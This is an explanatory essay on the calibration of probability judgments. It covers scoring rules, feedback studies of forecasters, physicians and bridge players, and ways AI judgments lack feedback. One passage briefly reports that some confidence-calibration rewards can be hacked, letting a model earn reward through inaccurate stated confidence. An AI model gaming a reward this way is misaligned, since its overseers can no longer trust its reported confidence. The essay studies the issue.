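# Which alignment-relevant judgments by AI systems lack the feedback that calibration needs

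## Calibration and the feedback that can produce it

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a judge states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days she gives an 80% chance of rain, about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance, and so on. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied calibration in people for decades. It now matters for AI systems too, because people ask large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) how sure they are and sometimes act on the answer.

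Suppose a developer asks a model how likely a piece of code is to pass its tests, and how likely the model's own public release is to lead to a catastrophe. The tests take minutes to run, so the developer can collect thousands of such predictions along with their outcomes. The prediction about release may never be scored. If the developer releases the model and a year passes without a catastrophe, one could still happen later. If the developer holds the model back because the prediction was alarming, nobody learns whether the alarm was justified.

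Companies' own answers to the release question are hard to score too. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Without numbers attached to those words, it is unclear what outcomes would show either to be wrong. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does attach numbers to such terms, using "extremely likely" for a probability of at least 95% and "likely" for at least 66%.

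### Scoring a set of forecasts

To test calibration, researchers usually collect many probability judgments whose answers are known or soon will be, and group similar ones, such as those between 60% and 69%. They then plot the proportion of each group that came true against the group's average stated probability. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) quotes this procedure from the older psychological literature. For a calibrated judge, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size.

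Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose three forecasters cover the same 100 days, 50 of them rainy. Forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives 80% on 50 of the days, 40 of which are rainy, and 20% on the other 50, 10 of which are rainy. Both are calibrated, but only B's forecasts show which days are more likely to be rainy. Forecaster C sorts the days as B does but gives 100% and 0%, which makes C overconfident.

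| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A and B are both calibrated, but only B helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, counting ties as half. A gets 0.5, the same as guessing. B and C both get 0.80, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts and C's exaggeration doesn't change the order. The exaggeration does show up in the calibration column. C is certain every day but right on 80 days out of 100, so it is overconfident, meaning that its stated probabilities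 of being right are higher on average than the rate at which it is right.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and lower is better. B's squared error is 0.04 on the 80 days when the forecast leaned the right way and 0.64 on the other 20, which averages to 0.16. The score can also be split into parts, starting with 0.25 for the variability of the weather, since half the days are wet. This part is the same whatever anyone forecasts. B subtracts 0.09 by distinguishing wet days from dry ones. C subtracts the same 0.09 but adds 0.04 for miscalibration.

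Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score because earlier ones tempted forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his values are double those in the table.) The reason it removes the temptation takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* and announces *p*, her expected score is

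*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The plain difference between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, behaves quite differently. A forecaster who believes 80% would then expect a penalty of 0.32 for announcing 80% and only 0.20 for announcing 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition: a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one she gets by stating what she believes, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score.

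They also warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations. In a desert where rain falls on 5% of days, a forecaster who announces 5% every morning needs no skill to get a Brier score of about 0.05, which is much better than B's.

### Which cases to count

Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If B forecasts an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, B may have done nothing wrong, since one in five such days should be dry. Any claim about calibration therefore requires a reference class, the set of similar cases over which someone measures the frequency.

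Whether a forecaster counts as calibrated can depend on which cases are grouped together. Dawid imagines weather that alternates strictly between wet and dry days, and a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster is calibrated over all days, but not over the odd days alone, when it always rains. Dawid illustrates a related difficulty for individuals with the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. One could estimate this risk from the death rate among men of Sam's age, or among men of his age who smoke as he does, and the two rates will differ. Adding more detail does not obviously solve the problem, because the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam.

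Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration within groups can guarantee that equal scores mean the same thing only if the problem has already been solved, and that a general solution would make the calibration unnecessary. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues instead that the metaphysical form of the problem arises only for theories in which each event has one true probability, and that it is not really a problem at all. The practical problem seems to remain either way, since even someone who denies that true probabilities exist has to decide which cases to count.

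For the code question, similar programming tasks attempted by the same model are an obvious reference class. For the release question, one could use all public releases of language models so far, which are numerous but may have little in common with the next one. One could instead use only releases of models about as capable as the new one, but there may be none.

The class also has to be large. Among 50 days with a true 80% chance of rain, luck alone moves the observed proportion by about six percentage points in either direction, so 50 cases cannot reliably show whether the right forecast was 80% or 75%. Rare events need far more cases.

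### Kinds of feedback

People can try to improve a judge by giving it different kinds of information. Outcome feedback is what happened in the case judged, for example that it rained. Calibration feedback summarises the judge's record over many cases, for example that it was right 70% of the time when it said 90%. Information about the environment concerns the subject matter rather than the judge's record, as when a doctor learns that high fever goes with pneumonia.

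Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared calibration feedback with information about the subject being judged. Eighty-four psychology students with no training in art history saw 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard to judge and half easy, and gave the probability that each came from the later of two given periods. Some students then saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it for a few minutes with an experimenter, who especially stressed avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. Others attended a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

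| Overconfidence, in percentage points | Hard slides, before → after | Easy slides, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 |
| No feedback | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence, though the drop was significantly larger than the control group's only on the hard slides. It had no detectable effect on discrimination. The lecture raised students' accuracy on the hard slides from 57% to 71%, and their discrimination there improved much more than the control group's. But their confidence rose at least as fast as their knowledge, and significantly faster on the easy slides. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented its rules as more dependable than they were, and that students with no record of their own performance reasonably assumed they had learned a great deal.

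On the hard slides, the lecture group also ended with a better average Brier score (0.233) than the students who had received calibration feedback (0.259). An improving Brier score is therefore not proof that calibration is improving.

One two-hour session with students is limited evidence. The calibration group also received advice along with the graph, and afterwards its members mostly kept to probabilities between 30% and 70%, so they may have learned to be cautious more than to judge their own accuracy. Still, other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments, with detailed feedback on their record after each session, and found that almost all the learning followed the first round of feedback.

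Feedback that gives only the outcomes has a weaker record. In a forecasting experiment reported in *The effects of feedback and training* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), simple outcome feedback had very little effect on performance. Stone and Opel describe two other experiments with opposite results. In one, people answered practice questions that were harder than they looked, and learning the answers eliminated their overconfidence on later questions. In the other, learning the answers to a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. Their explanation is that outcomes help calibration to the extent that they show people how well they are doing.

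Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who sees each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This holds for any set of days chosen using only what was known beforehand. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that if the outcomes stay hidden, the guarantee holds for a set of events the judge regards as interchangeable only if the judge also regards them as independent.

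Suppose a judge gives 90% to each of a hundred statements, all of which rest on one assumption that has a 90% chance of being right. The statements will be either all true or all false, depending on the assumption, so the observed frequency will be 100% or 0% even though each 90% was reasonable. A judge that saw the first few outcomes would adjust its later forecasts, but one that saw none could not. These theorems concern what an ideal judge expects of its own forecasts and do not show that anyone is in fact calibrated. Dawid himself found it awkward that such a judge must dismiss all evidence of its own miscalibration.

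### Reading a probability from a language model

The two main ways to measure a language model's confidence in an answer are to ask the model to state it in words ("80% sure") and to read off the probabilities it computes for the tokens, or small pieces of text, that make up the answer. The two often disagree. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five models fixed on four sets of questions and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read the token probabilities. The average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.57 after a bare question to 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70, so which method better separated correct from incorrect answers depended on the text before the answer.

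A model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated may still have information about whether its answers are accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is accurate, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the signal underlying their stated confidence.

### Training a judge and checking one

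Outcomes can be used to train the judge to give better probabilities, or to help others check the judge and decide how much to rely on it.

Training a language model usually means rewarding some outputs over others, and the choice of reward matters for the same reason that Brier's choice of score did. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so training improves the model's answers but makes it overconfident. *SanSi* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to subtract from the reward the probability the model gave its answer. Confident errors then earn the lowest reward, and on average training pushes the model toward a lower Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) also uses proper scoring rules to train models on the confidence they state. However, *On the effectiveness of reward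 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some rewards of this kind can be hacked, meaning that a model can earn reward through the confidence it reports without that confidence being accurate.

Checking a judge's calibration requires a record of stated probabilities and outcomes, and someone to compare them, but it doesn't change the judge. Kadane and Fischhoff prove that the judge's probabilities can't be corrected from outside by a rule that looks only at the number, such as treating every "80%" as 70% because the record shows 70%, without violating the laws of probability. If ten mutually exclusive outcomes each get 10% and the correction turns 10% into 15%, the total comes to 150%. A correction that takes the event into account can work, for instance one that lowers a forecaster's chances of rain and raises the chances of no rain to match. Kadane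 and Fischhoff think it is better to get calibrated judgments in the first place, through prompt and unambiguous feedback.

Developers often don't check calibration even where it would take little extra work. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although most of the benchmarks in those reports already mark each answer right or wrong. Meteorologists have checked their forecasts much more thoroughly. The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965, and by 1984 researchers had evaluated very large sets of probability forecasts in detail (Murphy and Winkler, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, 1984).

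## Why weather forecasters are calibrated and physicians often are not

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration in people. When US forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler's review *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015). The figure comes from Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), which reports that forecasters' probabilities for temperature were also reliable.

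Murphy and Winkler described one of their temperature experiments in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973). Weather Service forecasters normally gave temperature as a single figure or a range, without a probability. Over about seven months, two experienced forecasters in Denver also gave two ranges for each coming high and low, one with a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature and a wider one with a 75% chance. To set these ranges, a forecaster first named a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to fall above or below, then split each half the same way to get the 50% range, and then split the outer quarters to get the 75% range.

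Over 132 forecasts, the forecasters' 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and their 75% ranges did so 73% of the time. In a sample of that size, chance alone would typically shift a 50% proportion by about four points. The ranges averaged about 6 and 12 degrees Fahrenheit wide, which is narrow enough to be useful.

Two forecasters are a small sample, but they had little practice at putting probabilities on temperature. They had probably learned from their ordinary work, where they saw the actual temperature every day, how far temperature forecasts tend to miss. Their results don't show how they would have done on general-knowledge questions.

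### Experts and amateurs at bridge

In the card game bridge, two partners commit to winning a certain number of tricks, called a contract, and then play the hand to see whether they succeed. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren asked tournament players how likely contracts were to succeed. The experts were well calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

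Larrick and Feiler cite the study as a case of near-perfect calibration, while Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, list bridge players among people prone to overconfidence. The descriptions differ because the study's expert players were well calibrated and its amateurs were overconfident.

Amateur and expert bridge players both find out within minutes whether a contract has succeeded, so prompt and clear outcomes can't be enough to produce calibration. The experts had presumably played many more hands, but people who judge contracts badly are also less likely to become experts. Keren compared existing groups, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of selection. The amateurs may also have had a harder task, because they make more mistakes in play, and an unforeseen mistake can make a contract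 fail even when it looks safe.

### Physicians' estimates

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but their estimates responded sensibly to differences in how strongly the presence or absence of a symptom predicts the disease. They also appeared to correctly use information about the base rate (how common the disease is). Their problem therefore seems to have been more with calibration than with discrimination.

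Physicians do worse on some written cases. *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a survey that asked practitioners how likely disease was before and after a test. Attending physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive X-ray, compared with 46% to 65% in the research literature, and at 50% after a negative one, compared with 10% to 19%. They put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, compared with 3% to 9%. *Generating pre-test probabilities* reports that earlier studies of clinicians' estimates found poor accuracy and wide variation, though many of those studies were small.

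Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) collected predictions from 56 pediatricians at different stages of training about the results of 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. The more highly trained pediatricians were better calibrated on X-rays and better at telling positive cases from negative ones, but neither ability improved regularly with training on throat cultures.

Feedback is one possible explanation for the difference. An X-ray result can arrive while the patient is still there, whereas a throat culture takes a day or more to grow, and by then the pediatrician may be thinking about other patients. But Berwick and Thibodeau credit training in their abstract and don't mention feedback there, and the difference could have other causes. A sore throat's appearance may be a poor predictor of the culture result. That would explain why the pediatricians got no better at sorting patients, but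 not why their calibration failed to improve. About 33% of the cultures were positive, so a pediatrician who answered "33%" for every child would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

### Regular cues, practice and related cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for studying the successes of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed about when to trust an expert's intuition and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that experts develop skilled intuition only in environments with regular cues, which they must learn through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

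A nurse in a neonatal ward can learn to recognise infections before the blood tests come back, because infected infants show early signs and the tests soon show whether the nurse was right. A stock trader has no such cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, the price would already have risen.

Rain forecasters have both informative cues and feedback on their forecasts. Physicians have them for some tasks and not for others, and Kahneman and Klein mention an earlier review that listed physicians both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it. Larrick and Feiler explain that emergency physicians learn little from outcomes because they usually see only the immediate results, later treatment makes the eventual outcome hard to interpret, and the patients who come back are not typical of those who were treated. Physicians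 also see X-ray results only for the patients they chose to X-ray.

Feedback can be worse than none when the person making a prediction also helps cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them. His predictions kept coming true, and he may even have been well calibrated on paper.

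Clear feedback also doesn't always change how confident people feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate.

Keren suggested that the cases must also be related closely enough for people to learn something from one about the next. A bridge player who misjudges a contract learns something about similar contracts, while someone who gets the date of a battle wrong learns very little about the length of a river. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, reviewed the experiments on this point. In one, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden, and their overconfidence disappeared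 only when they received feedback. In another, feedback had no effect on people's confidence in their answers to miscellaneous general-knowledge questions.

The evidence that feedback improves calibration is mixed. When people compared the sizes of European countries and capitals, which are closely related questions, feedback reduced underconfidence on the easy pairs but not overconfidence on the hard ones. In one experiment, feedback did reduce overconfidence on unrelated questions, but only when people answered on a computer, and each group had just 10 people.

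### Other explanations for overestimation

Physicians and weather forecasters differ in many ways besides feedback. Physicians' estimates may be high because the diseases in question are often rare. If a patient's true chance of having a disease is 5%, an estimate can be too low by at most 5 points but too high by as much as 95, so random errors will tend to raise the average. *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (1992) compared physicians' estimates for 250 patients with published rates of heart disease. The physicians overestimated the probability for the kinds of patient who rarely have the disease and underestimated it for the kinds who often do, as one would expect if errors pull estimates toward the middle.

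Low base rates therefore probably explain part of the overestimation. They can't explain Berwick and Thibodeau's result, because the proportions of positive X-rays and positive cultures were similar (29% and 33%). The effect of base rates also isn't entirely separate from that of feedback, since seeing outcomes is one of the main ways to learn that a disease is rare.

Another possibility is that physicians overestimate the probability of disease at least partly on purpose, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A commentator quoted by the medical news site the limbic wondered how much the practitioners' survey answers reflected a wish not to miss anything harmful.

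A physician can be cautious without overestimating the chance of disease. She can put the chance of pneumonia at 10% and still order an X-ray, because 10% is high enough to be worth checking. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, reports that most physicians did seem to have a cutoff probability above which they treated a patient as having the disease, though the cutoffs differed widely between physicians. If a physician's cutoff already reflects the harm of missing a case, raising her estimate for the same reason counts that harm twice. Physicians may do this anyway, and if so, more feedback might not stop them, because they may already know that most of the patients they worry about turn out to be healthy.

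Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. People are generally most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on very easy ones. This pattern is partly a result of arithmetic. Suppose someone can't tell hard questions from easy ones and says "70%" every time. If she gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, she will be 20 points overconfident on the hard ones and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones.

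Researchers can also create overconfidence by how they choose questions. Niu and Harvey note that early studies included many questions with counterintuitive answers, and that overconfidence shrank greatly when researchers picked questions at random from all those of a given type. Rain forecasts largely avoid this problem because forecasters issue one for every day instead of selecting days that will be surprising.

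The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2020) argues in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* that the selection of questions can make people look overconfident in a calibration study even if every probability they gave was reasonable on their evidence. For example, if researchers collected the statements that a perfectly calibrated person considers 80% likely and secretly removed the true ones, she would be wrong about all the rest, even though her judgment hadn't changed.

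Dorst accepts that calibration studies can be good evidence of irrationality in simple cases. Suppose a man is 80% confident in each of 50 answers to random, unrelated questions, and a researcher learns only how many were correct. She has no special knowledge of the questions, so if she knew what confidence was reasonable for him, she could adopt it as her own. In Dorst's example, she starts out 37.5% sure that he is substantially overconfident, meaning that the reasonable confidence for those answers would have averaged less than 75%. After learning that 35 were correct, she should be 78% sure.

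The inference is weaker if she also learns that he did unusually badly on the whole test, because the questions may have been misleading, and a reasonable person would then have done badly too. Dorst therefore wants researchers to work out how a rational person would score on a given test before they call anyone's score irrational.

This is mainly an argument about whether people deserve criticism. A physician whose "80%" predictions come true 40% of the time will mislead her patients even if the number was reasonable given what she knew. The argument is also consistent with the idea that feedback matters. If a physician trains at a hospital where pneumonia is common and then moves to a clinic where it is rare, her first estimates there may be too high for good reasons, and she needs to see the clinic's outcomes to find that out. Something similar may have affected the practitioner survey,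 since many respondents reportedly worked in places where disease was more common than the published rates.

### Experiments that supply feedback

Comparing professions can't show which of these differences is responsible, but an experiment can give feedback to some people and not others. In their first experiment, Niu and Harvey showed people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. For each country, participants forecast the next year's inflation and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten countries but not after the last ten, and the other group never saw it. The analysis covered 87 people.

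| Overconfidence, in percentage points | First ten countries | Last ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the first ten | 24 | 24 |
| No feedback | 29 | 38 |

Only about a quarter of the forecasts came within 20% of the true figure, while participants on average put the chance at around 50%. Feedback prevented the increase in overconfidence that occurred in the other group between the two halves. It did not make the feedback group less overconfident, although the title of Niu and Harvey's paper says that feedback reduces overconfidence. Niu and Harvey's explanation is that people expect to improve with practice and so become more confident, unless they can see that they aren't improving.

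Their second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, gave some participants feedback after each of the first ten countries, others after every second country and others after every fifth. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about five points overall, and receiving it twice helped as much as receiving it ten times. The benefit lasted after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder while someone was checking.

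They learned fairly little. In both experiments, people were most overconfident about the countries whose inflation was hardest to forecast, and this pattern persisted because feedback lowered their confidence by about the same amount for hard and easy countries. Similarly, seeing their own calibration made Stone and Opel's students less overconfident in the art-history experiment but no better at discriminating.

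These experiments are better evidence that feedback affects confidence than any comparison of forecasters with physicians. They also show how much overconfidence can remain after a little feedback. Ten outcomes are far fewer than a weather forecaster sees in a year, but since ten worked no better than two, a hundred might not have removed the overconfidence either.

### A three-year forecasting tournament

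Moore and colleagues analysed a much longer record, from a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events, such as whether a particular cardinal would be the next pope. IARPA picked questions that were hard to predict. Forecasters could update their probabilities as often as they liked, and saw their Brier scores and leaderboard rank.

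The researchers compared the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome she considered most likely with how often those outcomes occurred. Average confidence was 65.4% and average accuracy 63.3%, a difference of about 2 points, though the abstract reports overconfidence of 3%. Moore and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found average overconfidence of 9 points, and Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, which found an average of 12.

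They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training beforehand or no training. The training warned about overconfidence and advised people to consider how often similar events had happened.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
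| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, an hour of training halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. Overconfidence was worst at the top of the scale. Forecasters said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of these came true.

The tournament is evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, because IARPA chose hard questions and the forecasters were still only slightly overconfident. Moore and colleagues also compare their forecasters' average Brier score in the last week of each question, 0.14, with 0.13 for meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts. That comparison is less informative, because Brier scores depend on how predictable the events are.

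The effect of feedback is harder to determine because every forecaster received it. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that its quality and regularity were important. But they also point out that if feedback and experience were essential, calibration should have improved over the three years, and that people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. In the first month of the tournament, confidence (59%) was already close to accuracy (57%). Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and the organisers calculated the first scores only after ten questions had closed, so forecasters probably made most of those early forecasts before receiving any feedback.

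Something else must therefore have produced the good calibration at the start. The volunteers were unusually interested in world events, and nearly all of them had a university degree. Moore and colleagues doubt that education was the reason, since it only weakly predicted performance within the group, but a group with so few non-graduates is a poor test of education's effect. The online form may have helped by making forecasters give a probability to every possible outcome. They also knew from the beginning that they would be scored. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which merely expecting prompt, accurate feedback made people less inclined to overrate themselves.

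### Which conditions look necessary

Of the conditions for calibration, the one most likely to be necessary is access to information about how often judgments of the relevant kind turn out to be right. Without it, a match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies would be a coincidence. This information can come from sources other than one's own past cases. Tournament forecasters could look up how often similar events had happened, and a medical student can learn from a textbook how common pneumonia is.

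Calibration also seems to require cases that resemble each other in relevant ways, because otherwise frequencies from old cases don't help predict a new one. The experimental support is thin, and much of it comes from small studies of quiz questions, but it is hard to see how a judge could be calibrated without such similarity.

Kahneman and Klein asked when experts make accurate judgments, which requires regular cues. But someone with no useful cues can still be calibrated if the overall frequency stays fairly steady, by stating that frequency each time, as the weather forecaster who always said 50% did.

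The other features of weather forecasting are associated with calibration, but the evidence that they cause it is weaker. Long experience didn't improve calibration in the tournament, and self-rated expertise was only weakly related to it. More frequent feedback made no difference in Niu and Harvey's experiment. None of these studies varied the wait for an outcome while holding all else constant, so they don't show whether feedback has to be prompt or only has to arrive eventually.

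It is unclear how much of forecasters' better calibration comes from seeing outcomes and how much from expecting to be scored. Weather forecasters and tournament forecasters do both, while a physician estimating the chance of pneumonia often does neither. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling half the participants that they will be scored, and showing outcomes to half of those who were told and half of those who were not.

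## The ways in which feedback can be missing

A physician who orders too few X-rays could check more of her pneumonia estimates by ordering more. But no X-ray would show her how a patient she treated with antibiotics would have fared without them.

Judgments by AI systems can lack feedback in at least seven ways. The table gives a yes-or-no question for each, and a judgment lacks feedback in that way if the answer is yes. Many judgments have several of these problems.

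| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The outcome is late | Will the judge make many more judgments of this kind before it learns how this one turned out? |
| The outcome is rare | Could the judge's whole record easily contain no such event, even if the stated probability were several times too low? |
| The outcome is censored | Does the judgment decide whether anyone finds out? |
| No agreed fact settles the question | Could two people agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the judgment was right? |
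| The judgment changes the outcome | Would the event have been more or less likely if the judge had kept its estimate to itself? |
| The thing judged changes | Will a different version have replaced it before the outcome arrives? |
| A grader's approval replaces the fact | Could a false answer score as well as a true one by convincing the grader? |

### Late outcomes

Suppose a programming assistant recommends a database design and estimates a 30% chance that the company will have to replace it within two years. The outcome will be clear, but the company may have to wait two years to learn it. If the assistant makes a thousand such forecasts a day, it will make about 730,000 before anyone can finish scoring the first day's, and they may all contain the same error.

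Scoring the forecasts early can be misleading. After six months, the only designs with a settled outcome are the ones that companies have already replaced, because no design has yet lasted two years. Suppose the forecasts give each of 100 designs a 30% chance of being replaced within two years, and companies do replace 30 of them, at an even pace. After six months, they will have replaced seven or eight. The failure rate is then 100% if only settled cases count, or about 8% if the remaining designs count as successes. Both results make the forecasts look badly wrong, even though 30% was exactly right.

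Waiting solves this problem if somebody stores the forecasts and checks them later. A developer who can't wait could instead ask for the chance of replacement within six months, though good calibration over six months doesn't guarantee good calibration over two years.

### Rare outcomes

An AI agent that runs commands on a user's computer might estimate the chance that a command will destroy files the user can't recover. The result is visible at once, but such accidents may be so rare that the agent's record contains none.

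If the chance of an accident is *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, the chance of no accidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A thousand commands without an accident are therefore compatible with an accident rate as high as 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the agent would need about three million commands without an accident.

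The occasions also have to be independent. If the agent makes its mistake only on one operating system, a million correct commands on another provide no information about that mistake.

Rarity also weakens training. A forecaster who states the wrong probability worsens her expected Brier score by the square of the error, which is tiny when both numbers are close to zero. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is more sensitive here. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected cost of the error is

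*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

| True chance | Stated chance | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.026 |

The Brier score penalizes saying 70% instead of 80% about 12,000 times as much as understating a 1-in-1,000 risk of an accident tenfold. If a developer trains an agent on a mixture of common and rare events, the rare ones will therefore barely affect the result. The score also penalizes a tenfold overstatement of the risk a hundred times as much as a tenfold understatement, although understatement is the more dangerous mistake for an agent that can destroy files.

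The logarithmic score penalises the 70% error only about 18 times as much as the tenfold understatement. This makes it the better choice for rare events, but it can't make up for events that haven't happened. With a true accident rate of 0.001, a batch of 500 commands will contain no accident about 61% of the time. In those batches, an agent that always said 0.0001 gets a better score under either rule than one that correctly said 0.001. Proper scoring rules favour the right probability only on average, and it may take thousands of cases for that advantage to show.

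More data eventually helps. A developer can observe accidents sooner by building tests full of traps, but the agent then learns the accident rate in those tests, which may be quite different from the rate in ordinary use. Nobody can collect thousands of trials for a catastrophe caused by a model's release.

### Censored outcomes

Sometimes the outcome exists and is common enough, but people see it only when the judgment goes one way. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, examined what physicians at an outpatient clinic could learn from chest X-rays. The physicians relied on X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it, so they got confirmation only for the cases they had suspected enough to X-ray.

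Physicians preferred to use the signs associated with pneumonia in this incomplete set of cases. These signs predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs associated with all the pneumonia cases in the data.

Suppose, for example, that 20 patients have pneumonia, ten with a fever and ten without. The physicians X-ray everyone with a fever but only one in ten of the others. They will find about ten cases with a fever and one without, and may conclude that pneumonia nearly always causes a fever. They will then have even more reason to reserve X-rays for patients with a fever.

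Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski concluded that incomplete feedback may sustain inefficient habits of ordering X-rays. Their data fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the physicians might have learned the same signs at medical school and ordered X-rays accordingly. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes a similar loop in medicine as a whole, in which studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which in turn shapes whom they diagnose next.

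Sometimes a decision determines whether its outcome can be observed, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. This makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would do better than the judge, because judges don't choose at random whom to release. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for testing a new system come from the decision system that people hope to improve.

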